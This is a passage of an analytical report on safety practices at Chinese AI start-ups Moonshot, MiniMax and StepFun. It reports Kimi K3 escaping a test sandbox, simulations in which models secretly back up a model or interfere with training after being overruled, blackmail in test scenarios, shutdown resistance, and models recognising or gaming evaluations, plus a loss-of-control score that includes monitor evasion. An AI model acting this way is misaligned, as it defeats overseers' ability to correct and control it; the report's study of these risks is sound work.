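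Singer also told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails makes K3 "a very good hacking model". The incident is poor evidence for that claim, because downloading public files takes no hacking skill. The government assessment measured this skill directly and found K3 far behind the best American models.

Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Bloomberg either. The company may still have been investigating, so the lack of an immediate response is weak evidence of how seriously it took the matter.

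Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reported worse incidents in the preceding weeks. Their models left test environments and then hacked outside institutions, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, whereas K3 attacked nobody. The American incidents are a good reason not to treat this behaviour as peculiar to Chinese models, or to companies that say little about safety. But K3 was already available to the public, while some of the American incidents involved experimental models that the public couldn't yet use and that their developers could still hold back or retrain.

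On the scale used here, the incident is only slightly relevant to loss of control. K3 accessed something its testers had meant to block, but nobody reported difficulty stopping it. The incident is consistent with Moonshot's warning that K3 may make unexpected decisions when it meets an obstacle. It also gives developers a reason to check every exit from a sandbox before they trust a score.

### Sabotage and blackmail in simulations

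Researchers have also put Kimi models into invented situations where obeying people conflicts with something else the model might care about. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had each model act as a research agent at a fictional AI company. The team is about to train a model in a way that may remove its ability to report on its own inner states. The agent has objected, but the project's leader has overruled it. The agent can now go along with the decision, refuse to help, or interfere.

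Kimi K2.6 interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In ten, it blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team. In the other, it secretly backed up the model. The difference matters for control because people can't reverse an action they don't know about, even one as mild as saving a copy.

K2.6 interfered secretly in one of its 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 20, and the other ten models in none of their 200 runs combined. One case is too few to say confidently that K2.6 does this more often than those ten, since its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of Anthropic's models, and a different scenario might have led other models to interfere. Some of them work at Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but they also report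 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs, more often than K2.6.

Agarwal tested K3 on a version of an older scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail. K3 did so in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on the bare weights, depending on how he scored the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-4o did in 13% of runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 98%. K3 never chose the harmful option in two other scenarios, one about leaking secrets and one about murder. Each run was a single exchange without tools, so the model only had to write a harmful reply and couldn't act on it.

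Other results from the audit moved in the same direction. When Agarwal switched to the bare weights, K3's score for honesty under pressure fell from 94% to 51%, and the share of cases in which it tried to persuade a user towards undermining human control rose from 7% to 95%. The persuasion test measures whether a model will argue for something when prompted to, and a model can write a persuasive speech against human oversight without resisting oversight itself. A propagandist could use the speech, so the result is at least as relevant to misuse as to resistance to oversight.

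### Models that recognise a test

All of these results are harder to interpret because Kimi models often notice that they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, adapted one of Anthropic's misalignment tests and gave K2.6 a score of 60% for this awareness. The laboratory's founder, Clement Neo, worries that such models could deliberately game their examiners, according to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

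How often the models mention being evaluated depends heavily on the test. In the sabotage scenario, at most two of K2.6's 20 runs included a remark that it might be in an evaluation. On a set of tasks described in LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, about 61% of K3's runs included references to how it was being evaluated, more than twice the rate for Claude Sonnet 5. K3's reasoning sometimes referred to a "grader" that didn't exist. This may be a habit from training on many scored tasks, and a model with that habit might look for what would score well even when working for a real customer.

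Agarwal read 100 of K3's replies himself and judged that all of them recognised the test. In 53 the model named Anthropic, and in 42 it quoted the term "agentic misalignment". K3 had probably read about this type of test in training, so its answers, good or bad, are weak evidence of what it would do in a situation it had never read about.

But recognising a test did not reliably make K3 behave better. On the bare weights, it recognised the blackmail scenario as a test in 91% of runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of runs. It recognised the murder scenario as a test in 98% of runs and never took part. That may be because K3 won't help to kill anyone, or only because it recognised that nobody was at risk.

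### A Chinese test that includes MiniMax

MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 are among 13 models in a study led from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, wanted to estimate the risk before anyone loses control of a real system. They gave each model 29 tasks and combined the results into three scores, which they multiplied together:

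loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

Misaligned motive covers tendencies such as self-preservation and seeking power. Capability covers working alone, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Evasion covers behavior such as deceiving a monitor or hiding an ability during a test. The scores are multiplied because a model needs all three to be dangerous in this way. For example, a hypothetical model with 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion gets 0.04. If its evasion score rises to 0.5, the product rises fivefold to 0.2, even though the model is no more capable.

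Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts how the models behave in 400 longer simulated cases. In each case, a model could pursue a harmful aim while another model, GPT-4.1, checked its work. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the aim and got past the checker. Across the 13 models, the scores and the failure rates had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.54 and 0.95. The correlation was 0.57 when calculated on separate scenarios instead of averages.

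The score therefore predicts fairly well which models will fail in these simulations. Some agreement was to be expected, because the same team designed the tasks and the simulations, and built each simulation from the kinds of behaviour that the tasks measure. Nobody can yet compare the score with real losses of control. The study supports the view that more capable models aren't necessarily riskier, because GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro at a similar level of capability. Fine-tuning aimed at a model's particular weaknesses also lowered the failure rates, so a company that ran such tests could act on the results.

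Huang and colleagues' main comparisons involve GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen models. They also included MiniMax-M2.5, which means that researchers in China considered loss of control worth measuring in MiniMax's models. Its inclusion alone is not evidence that the model is safe or dangerous.

Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers. StepFun or MiniMax could be among them, but the summary in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* names only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as examples. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China (2026).

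Testers' priorities probably explain much of the gap, since outsiders could have tested MiniMax's published models or Step 5 Preview at any time after their weights came out. UK AISI chose to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the open model with the strongest cyber abilities, and K3 attracted attention because it came close to the best American models on general tests. A developer slightly behind the leaders can keep releasing models without an outside safety test, even when it advertises better cyber abilities, as MiniMax and StepFun both did in late 2026.

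## Pledges, safety policies and listing documents

A search found no frontier safety policy from Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun. Moonshot has stated a limit on cyber ability and MiniMax has a cooperation agreement with a safety consultancy, but the search found no similar step by StepFun. DeepSeek published a policy in December 2026 that covers loss of control. That policy is a fair standard for the other three, since DeepSeek also releases its weights and works under the same government.

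### The two pledges of 2024

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that signed promised to set red lines for dangerous abilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed at the summit. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and Singer thinks those that stayed away did not necessarily lack interest. Companies could also join later, so one of the three start-ups may have done so, and it would be breaking its promise if it still has no policy.

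In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar document, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to red-team for severe threats, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to organise themselves to keep advanced systems secure. They also promised to protect data and critical infrastructure, to take suitable precautions with open-source releases, and to support research into the risks of large models. The Chinese commitments emphasise red lines much less than the Seoul commitments do.

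It is unclear whether Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun signed. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, names seven of the seventeen signatories: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei, the security firm Qihoo 360 and a subsidiary of ByteDance. It doesn't name the other ten. Singer writes that most companies making powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two pledges. This makes it more likely that some of the three did, but doesn't show which.

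Singer sees the Chinese pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers were coming to agree on the need for safeguards against severe risks. Because some of its wording is identical to the Seoul text, he concludes that its drafters probably drew directly on that text. He points to a similar pattern in 2023, when China launched its own initiative on AI governance two weeks before joining the Bletchley Declaration, a British-organised international statement on AI risk. He expects the pledge to matter in China because the industry alliance behind it works under the guidance of the ministry of industry. The alliance's earlier proposals for self-regulation, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

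The China Media Project doubts that the two sides mean the same thing by safety. In March 2025 China's internet regulator released standards that also require red-teaming. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly, that covers 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to these standards. The China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave stock answers about the government's good work, while Alibaba's suggested some programmes and also praised the government.

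These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Singer's evidence is about where the wording came from and the China Media Project's is about what developers have to do in practice. A company could sign a text modelled on Seoul and then keep its promise to red-team by testing only for forbidden speech. But every developer has to obey the content rules, so helping to draft them doesn't show that a company has no wider idea of safety. Moonshot's test of Kimi K2 in July 2025 covered insults and sexual material along with chemical and biological weapons. If one of the three did sign, outsiders could still learn little from the signature about which risks the company had in mind, and they would have no score or threshold to check.

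### DeepSeek's policy as a yardstick

DeepSeek published a summary of its AI risk management policy on 3 December 2026, two years after signing the pledge. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) lists the four areas the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception on a large scale to change what people do or believe. DeepSeek's description of loss of control fits the last row of the scale used here.

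DeepSeek assesses the risks of its hosted service and of publishing weights separately. It requires any model it plans to publish to be tested in all four areas without the filters on its servers, because those filters don't come with the weights. Moonshot would have learned something from such tests, because Agarwal got sharply different results for Kimi K3 on Moonshot's filtered service and on the bare weights.

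In each area, DeepSeek then compares the new model with the strongest existing open-weight model and the best closed model, and uses the comparison to place it in one of three tiers. The table combines the conditions in ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
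|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses the red lines, reduces the risks, tests without filters and considers a staged release; its ethics committee approves |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | DeepSeek analyses the red lines, shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and keeps a written record; its ethics committee approves |

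DeepSeek will not release the model if it judges the risk unacceptable. The margin required for L3 allows for mistakes in testing. To use invented figures, if the red line is a 5% chance that a model contributes to a major attack, and the remaining risk is estimated from tests at 4%, plus or minus two points, the true figure could be 6%, so DeepSeek should withhold the weights.

Under DeepSeek's rules, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have been in L2 for cyberattacks, since an outside tester ranked it first among open models but below Anthropic's Mythos 5. The rules would then have required a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Moonshot's own limit applies only near the top of the scale, to models that would extend the frontier. It is stricter there in one respect, because Moonshot aims not to publish such models at all, whereas DeepSeek may publish an L3 model if it can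 show a sufficient margin. But Moonshot's limit covers only one of DeepSeek's four areas.

Under these tiers, a release by one of the three start-ups could reduce the checks that DeepSeek's model needs. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a hacking test and DeepSeek has built one that scores 70, which puts it in L2. If MiniMax then published the weights of a model that scored 75, without testing it for dangerous abilities, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and need fewer checks. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker who can already download the stronger model gains little from the weaker one. But the weaker model may be cheaper to run or easier to retrain for attacks. If every developer used this rule, one careless developer could reduce the checks that all the others did.

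DeepSeek's L3 and Moonshot's limit also require someone to measure where the frontier is. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can do this, though he was discussing American proposals to slow down.

Loss of control fits the tiers least well because they compare models' abilities. DeepSeek recognises that a model able to deceive people may have no tendency to do so, and that the danger also depends on what the model can access and where it runs. A model weaker than the best open one but much more inclined to resist shutdown would be in L1, and DeepSeek would be relying on the ordinary safety assessment to catch that tendency.

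DeepSeek also enforces its own policy. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law, models and products, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The written record for an L3 release is internal, so outsiders may never learn how DeepSeek justified its decision.

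### The outside assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A week before it published the policy, DeepSeek let an outside group, Concordia AI, report on its main model. DeepSeek paid for the report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), under terms meant to protect its independence. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. They also agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. A consultancy that hopes for more work still has some reason to be gentle with a client, but these terms remove the most direct ways for a client to influence a report.

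According to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, but it resisted attempts to shut it down in some tests. The August version was considerably safer than the April one, but people can get around the safeguards, as Stan (2026) also reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. The assessment came out on 26 November, more than three months after DeepSeek released the model.

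DeepSeek had privately evaluated frontier risks by September 2025, according to unnamed sources in a South China Morning Post report cited by Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. It published neither the results nor the scope. If the sources were right, DeepSeek was doing more than its publications showed that autumn, and the same could be true of MiniMax or StepFun now.

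### The curbs at Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba went further than DeepSeek in one way, by releasing the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before publishing it in November 2026. Ding and Anderson, who reported both measures for Bloomberg that month, link them to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for attacking important systems. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

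Withholding the weights is the stronger measure because it keeps the model under Alibaba's control. It also brings the company more business, since customers who want the full model have to go through Alibaba. The decision alone therefore doesn't show how much Alibaba worries about misuse.

According to Báo Mới, Tencent had two outside companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, assess Hy4 before it published the weights, so it could still have acted on their findings. Fangcun's founder, Xiaojian Li, told Ding and Anderson that removing cyberattack material from training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though no method eliminates the risk. Li has experience with such models, but his company had just assessed one for Tencent.

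Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also spoke openly about misuse. At an event in Hong Kong in November, he said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. Yao had joined the panel discussion at AGI-Next by video link in January. Yang spoke at AGI-Next about a threat to humanity but did not name any kind of misuse.

Before Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems. In September it worked with Concordia on a framework for managing the risks of open models. Zhipu is a start-up, like Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, so a developer doesn't need Alibaba's or Tencent's resources to take such steps.

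### What the three start-ups have in place

Moonshot's limit is the only rule any of the three companies has published on when to withhold weights. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, Moonshot was also reviewing its Kimi agents after researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Such a review can improve Moonshot's own service and its next model, but not the copies people have already downloaded. It isn't clear what Moonshot concluded, and its stated limit still doesn't mention biology.

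MiniMax's agreement with Concordia is the best sign so far that somebody at the company has thought about catastrophic risk. According to Báo Mới, Concordia has signed formal cooperation agreements with MiniMax, DeepSeek and Huawei. Concordia specialises in the risks of advanced AI, so a company interested only in filtering forbidden content would have little reason to choose it. But an agreement could cover anything from a seminar to a full assessment, and no assessment like the one for V4 Pro has turned up for a MiniMax model. Outsiders cannot yet check any commitment MiniMax may have made under the agreement.

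StepFun has the least on record of the three companies, with no agreement or limit on its releases. It may have unpublished internal rules, as DeepSeek may have had in 2025.

Outside reviewers have mostly looked at Chinese developers as a group. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety disclosure but no matching result.

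The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. If a developer releases a large model with nine smaller versions and publishes safety results only for the large one, it scores 10%, even though that model is the most likely to be dangerous. The nine results published by launch are a better measure of what a user could know before choosing a model, and that record is very poor even if the count missed several. China Economic Review doesn't divide the results by company, so MiniMax and StepFun may have published some of the 31 or none. The count also ended before Moonshot published its figures for K3.1 Pro.

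*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers systems from seven Chinese developers, including MiniMax and Moonshot but not StepFun. It examines the danger of Chinese AI to American national security, not whether companies have good rules for their own models. No index or outside body appears to have graded the three companies' safety policies, which is unsurprising because there is so little to grade.

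### What a listing document can show

MiniMax is the only one of the three listed on a stock exchange, so it had to publish a prospectus before trading began in January 2026. It isn't yet clear whether the prospectus or MiniMax's later reports to shareholders discuss catastrophic risk. According to press reports, StepFun and Moonshot have been preparing to list in Hong Kong, but no prospectus from either has been found.

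A prospectus is a different kind of evidence from an interview because a false statement in it can have legal consequences. In Hong Kong, investors who lose money as a result can seek compensation from the company's directors, and the people who approved the prospectus can face criminal charges. Leaving out something important can also make a prospectus misleading. A founder can say on a podcast that his models are safe with little risk, but his lawyers would want evidence before letting him say so in a prospectus.

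The same liability encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of, since a warning protects the company if something goes wrong. A standard sentence about the misuse of AI is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the company is worried, while its absence would be stronger evidence that no one is. For example, imagine that 95 out of 100 companies with worried managers include such a sentence, and 85 out of 100 with unworried managers do too. A worried company is then only about 1.1 times as likely as an unworried one to include the sentence, but an unworried company is three times as likely to omit it.

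The wording of a company's warnings matters more than their number. A warning that its models could produce inappropriate content and damage its reputation would be about content safety. A warning that criminals could use its open weights for cyberattacks, and that it can't withdraw them, would be about misuse. A warning that its agents might act against instructions and resist correction would be about loss of control. Such a warning is better evidence if it describes the company's own products than if it could appear in any technology company's prospectus.

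A prospectus also describes dangers in terms of the losses they could cause shareholders. A pathogen made with a model's help could kill millions, yet the prospectus might mention it only as a source of lawsuits and stricter rules. That is appropriate in a document for investors, but it means that even a complete and honest list of risks may reveal little about how a founder weighs harm to everyone else.

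MiniMax wrote its prospectus before the most serious incidents of 2026, when American companies' agents attacked outside institutions and Kimi K3 got out of its test environment. Its annual report for 2026 will be its first to cover a full year of such events. Standard wording tends to stay the same from year to year, so if the company adds a passage on agents that exceed their instructions, the change from the earlier text will be more informative than the passage alone. Any prospectus from StepFun or Moonshot would come after the incidents, so neither company could use timing as an excuse for leaving the subject out.

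### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on developers to advance the most capable AI more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The prominent replies in China came from the state. *China Daily* called the appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Channel NewsAsia, a Singaporean broadcaster. A foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and vicious competition would disrupt AI governance. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argued in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem.

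There is no known answer from Yang, Yan, Jiang or Yin, though one of them may have commented in an interview or on social media. After the state's newspapers had published their views, a founder who agreed with Amodei would also have had good reason to keep quiet. Their silence here is therefore weaker evidence than Yang's silence in 2024, when friendly interviewers asked him about the effects of AGI.

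All three companies kept releasing models. Moonshot and MiniMax each announced one in October, and StepFun launched Step 5 on 1 December. In November Yan repeated that he intended to publish weights until AGI. ChinaTalk's commentators described Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank". The October releases are weak evidence of what the companies decided in September, because they would have begun training those models earlier. Still, none of the three is known to have delayed a model or paused training in response to the calls, whereas OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards.

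On 30 November, Liu reports, Amodei made a more specific proposal, suggesting that developers consider a speed limit on recursive self-improvement so that AI systems don't advance their successors faster than people can manage. The proposal bears on all three companies' plans. Yang has predicted models that evolve on their own, and Yan wants to build an AI researcher. StepFun launched Step 5 the next day and listed AI development among its improved abilities. The launch came too soon to be a reply to Amodei, but the company was advertising progress in the kind of work he had suggested limiting.

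When the leading developers slow down, a developer behind them has a weaker case for saying that appeals to slow the frontier aren't meant for it. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safety work. UK AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. If that lag held generally and developers of open models kept their pace, a two-month delay by all the leading developers would let open models close between a quarter and a half of the gap. A company that had put off writing a safety policy because it was behind would then have less time to write one.

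## Whether funding and competition explain the silence

Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun all depend on investors' money, and one explanation for their silence is that talk of catastrophe would be bad for business.

1. The companies depend on investors who expect fast growth.
2. Talk of catastrophe would put off those investors, or customers, or the authorities that approve a stock-market listing.
3. Safety staff and tests cost money and computing power that the companies lack.
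4. So the companies say little about catastrophic risk and publish few tests for it.

The first premise is clearly true. There is little evidence for the second, and the third holds mainly for delaying a release, which is one kind of safety work.

### Who pays for the three companies

Investors valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and at about $50 billion by October 2026. The table combines figures from Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding*, The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) and a later Straits Times report.

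| When | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| Early 2026 | $700 million | $10 billion |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| After K3's launch in July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| By October 2026 | Not reported | About $50 billion |

Alibaba and Tencent are among Moonshot's backers. The venture arm of the food-delivery company Meituan led the May round, and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile took part, according to iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* (2026). Moonshot is considering raising up to $5 billion more by listing in Hong Kong in early 2027.

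MiniMax raised HK$4.6 billion (about $590 million) when it listed in January 2026. Dong (2026), in *印奇挂帅后，阶跃星辰要做大模型第三股？*, reports that the offer to the Hong Kong public was more than 1,800 times oversubscribed. MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was only $53 million, though it had grown by over 170% in a year.

StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan ($717 million) the same month without listing, more than either MiniMax or Zhipu got from their share sales, according to Brasil 247's *Chinesa StepFun capta US$ 717 milhões e supera IPOs de rivais*. The Standard's *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round* reports that it raised about $2.5 billion in May from investors including the phone maker ZTE and several suppliers of phone parts. Investment vehicles of the Shanghai city and district governments also own shares, and sources quoted in The Standard's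 *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026) call the company "heavily backed by state capital". Keeping its investors happy therefore partly means keeping officials happy.

All these investors are paying for growth. *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported in June that StepFun expected revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan in 2026 and that its main investors had proposed a valuation of up to $12 billion, roughly 70 times that revenue. Moonshot's valuation is about 50 times its annual recurring revenue of $1 billion. At these valuations, anything that slows growth could cost the owners a lot of money.

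### What safety work would cost

The three companies have much less to spend than their American rivals. Moonshot's four rounds of known size in the table total $6.7 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. StepFun has a little over 500 employees and MiniMax had nearly 400 in January, while the two American companies employ thousands.

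Computing power is scarce too. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that American export controls on chips limit what Chinese developers can do, and that they "talk about it all the time". While Moonshot is using a chip for a safety test, it can't use that chip to serve paying customers.

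Competition on price makes this worse. Text produced by DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs about one thirty-fifth as much as text from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026). Investors talk of a "DeepSeek death zone", in which a company struggles to survive because its models are neither better nor cheaper than DeepSeek's. Guo (2026), in *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念*, explains that developers who pay for access to a model can easily switch to the cheapest one. Two other well-known Chinese start-ups, Baichuan and 01.AI, have already given up on general-purpose models. MiniMax's share price fell when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

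Moonshot has partly escaped this pressure. In July 2025 it charged $2.50 per million output tokens for K2, while OpenAI charged $8 for a comparable model, as TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reports. A year later it priced K3 at roughly $12 per million tokens, which Axios describes as close to the price of Anthropic's mid-tier models.

Money and chips are tight, but most safety work would use little of either. A founder can warn about loss of control for nothing, and writing a safety policy takes some weeks of staff time. Tests cost more. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company spends $3 million a year on ten specialists and $7 million on computing power and outside experts. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* reports that Moonshot held $1.4 billion in cash at the end of 2025. The $10 million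 total would be about 0.7% of that, and ten people would be about 2% of StepFun's staff.

ByteDance, which is far richer than any of the three, set up a team for alignment and preparedness in November 2026. That fits the idea that companies hire safety staff once they can afford them. But Moonshot's record is evidence against it. Moonshot published its broadest safety test with K2 in July 2025, before all the rounds in the table. It published no test of that kind with K2.5 or in the launch post for K3, although it had much more money by then. It also had enough money to train a second, unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro to measure the effect of its filter.

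Delaying a model is the main expense. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from $300 million in June 2026 to more than $1 billion in August. If K3 caused the whole increase, launching it a month later would have cost about $58 million in sales, since monthly revenue rose from $25 million to about $83 million. The harm to fundraising might have been greater. Moonshot had hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion that summer and got $3.5 billion because investors were excited about K3. DeepSeek was about to update its own model, which might have drawn some of that attention if K3 had launched a month later.

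Commercial pressure is therefore a much better explanation for why none of the three companies has announced that it would hold a model back for months than for why their founders say so little. A founder could talk about danger and publish test results without postponing anything. But he might worry that if he called a model dangerous, people would ask why he was still releasing it on schedule. In that case, the commercial pressure to avoid delay would also be a reason for silence.

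### Whether warnings put investors off

No investor is known to have refused to back an AI company because its founder warned of catastrophe. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned about catastrophic risk for years, yet in October private-market prices valued the companies at $954 billion and $1.32 trillion respectively, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*. Businesses also keep buying from them.

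These two cases may not tell us much about a Chinese start-up. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and its investors knew that safety was a focus of the company. Someone who invested in MiniMax because of its chat and video apps might react differently if Yan began talking about extinction.

Zhipu is a closer comparison. It was a Chinese start-up that depended on venture capital when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and nineteen months later it listed in Hong Kong, one day before MiniMax. Hong Kong's exchange and the Chinese authorities both allowed the listing. Public demand in Hong Kong for Zhipu's shares was enormous, though somewhat lower than for MiniMax's. By May 2026, Zhipu's market value was about $56 billion and MiniMax's was about $33 billion. Many things affect a share price, so this doesn't show that the pledge helped Zhipu, but signing it didn't stop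 the company from going public.

Moonshot's investors do not seem easily frightened. Yang said at AGI-Next in January 2026 that AGI could threaten humanity, and by May the company was worth $20 billion. In August an American start-up announced that Moonshot's model K3 had left its test environment. The White House had accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted chips, and Chinese regulators opened a data-security investigation. Investors still raised the company's valuation to about $50 billion by October.

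Then, on 24 October, Moonshot stated its limit on cyber ability. The Straits Times had reported earlier that month that the company had filed confidentially for its listing, so Moonshot was willing to discuss a serious danger while bankers were preparing to sell its shares. This is only a weak test of the second premise, because the last private round had already closed and a company may sound more responsible announcing a precaution than saying its product might end civilisation.

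Funding could explain the silence even if founders only believed that investors would mind. Yang's record hints at this. He named no dangers in his interview of February 2024, when Moonshot was a young company that needed money. etnet's *Kimi完成5億美元C輪融資* (2025) reports that on 31 December 2025 he told staff the company held over 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to list. Ten days later he raised the threat to humanity on stage. Perhaps he felt freer to speak once the company was financially secure. But two occasions are very few, and the subject had also become more prominent in those two years. Sun also reported that Yang told other founders in May 2024 not to fear rejection by investors, which doesn't suggest that he chose every word to please them.

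### DeepSeek without investors

If dependence on investors causes the silence, a company without outside investors should speak more freely. DeepSeek is the best test of this because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it for years through his hedge fund. He had no outside shareholders to please and was not preparing for a stock market listing.

DeepSeek published little about catastrophic risk in that period. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, it didn't mention any pre-release safety tests in the document describing the model, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run some privately, but it had no investors, so concern about investors wouldn't explain why it left them out.

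DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan. By October it had raised about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion, in its latest round. It published its risk policy in December. DeepSeek became more open about catastrophic risk after it took investors' money, the opposite of what one would expect if funding explained the silence.

The terms of DeepSeek's June funding round left most investors with little they could do if they disliked a statement about risk. They had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they have no votes and can't sell for five years. The exception is China's state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and can vote. Liang also told investors in advance that he cared more about research on AGI than about early profits. DeepSeek's case shows that a developer can stay quiet without investor pressure, but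 it is weak evidence of how ordinary investors would behave.

A stock market listing may encourage disclosure. DeepSeek and Moonshot are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and both published something about dangerous abilities in the last three months of 2026. Lawyers and bankers dislike surprises, and a written policy gives them something to show investors who ask about open models and hacking. But China also proposed its export controls on hacking tools in October, so the two statements could equally be a response to the government.

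Dependence on investors doesn't always produce silence, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu spoke or signed while they were raising private money. Silence can also have other causes, as DeepSeek was quiet without depending on investors. Investor pressure could still make silence more likely.

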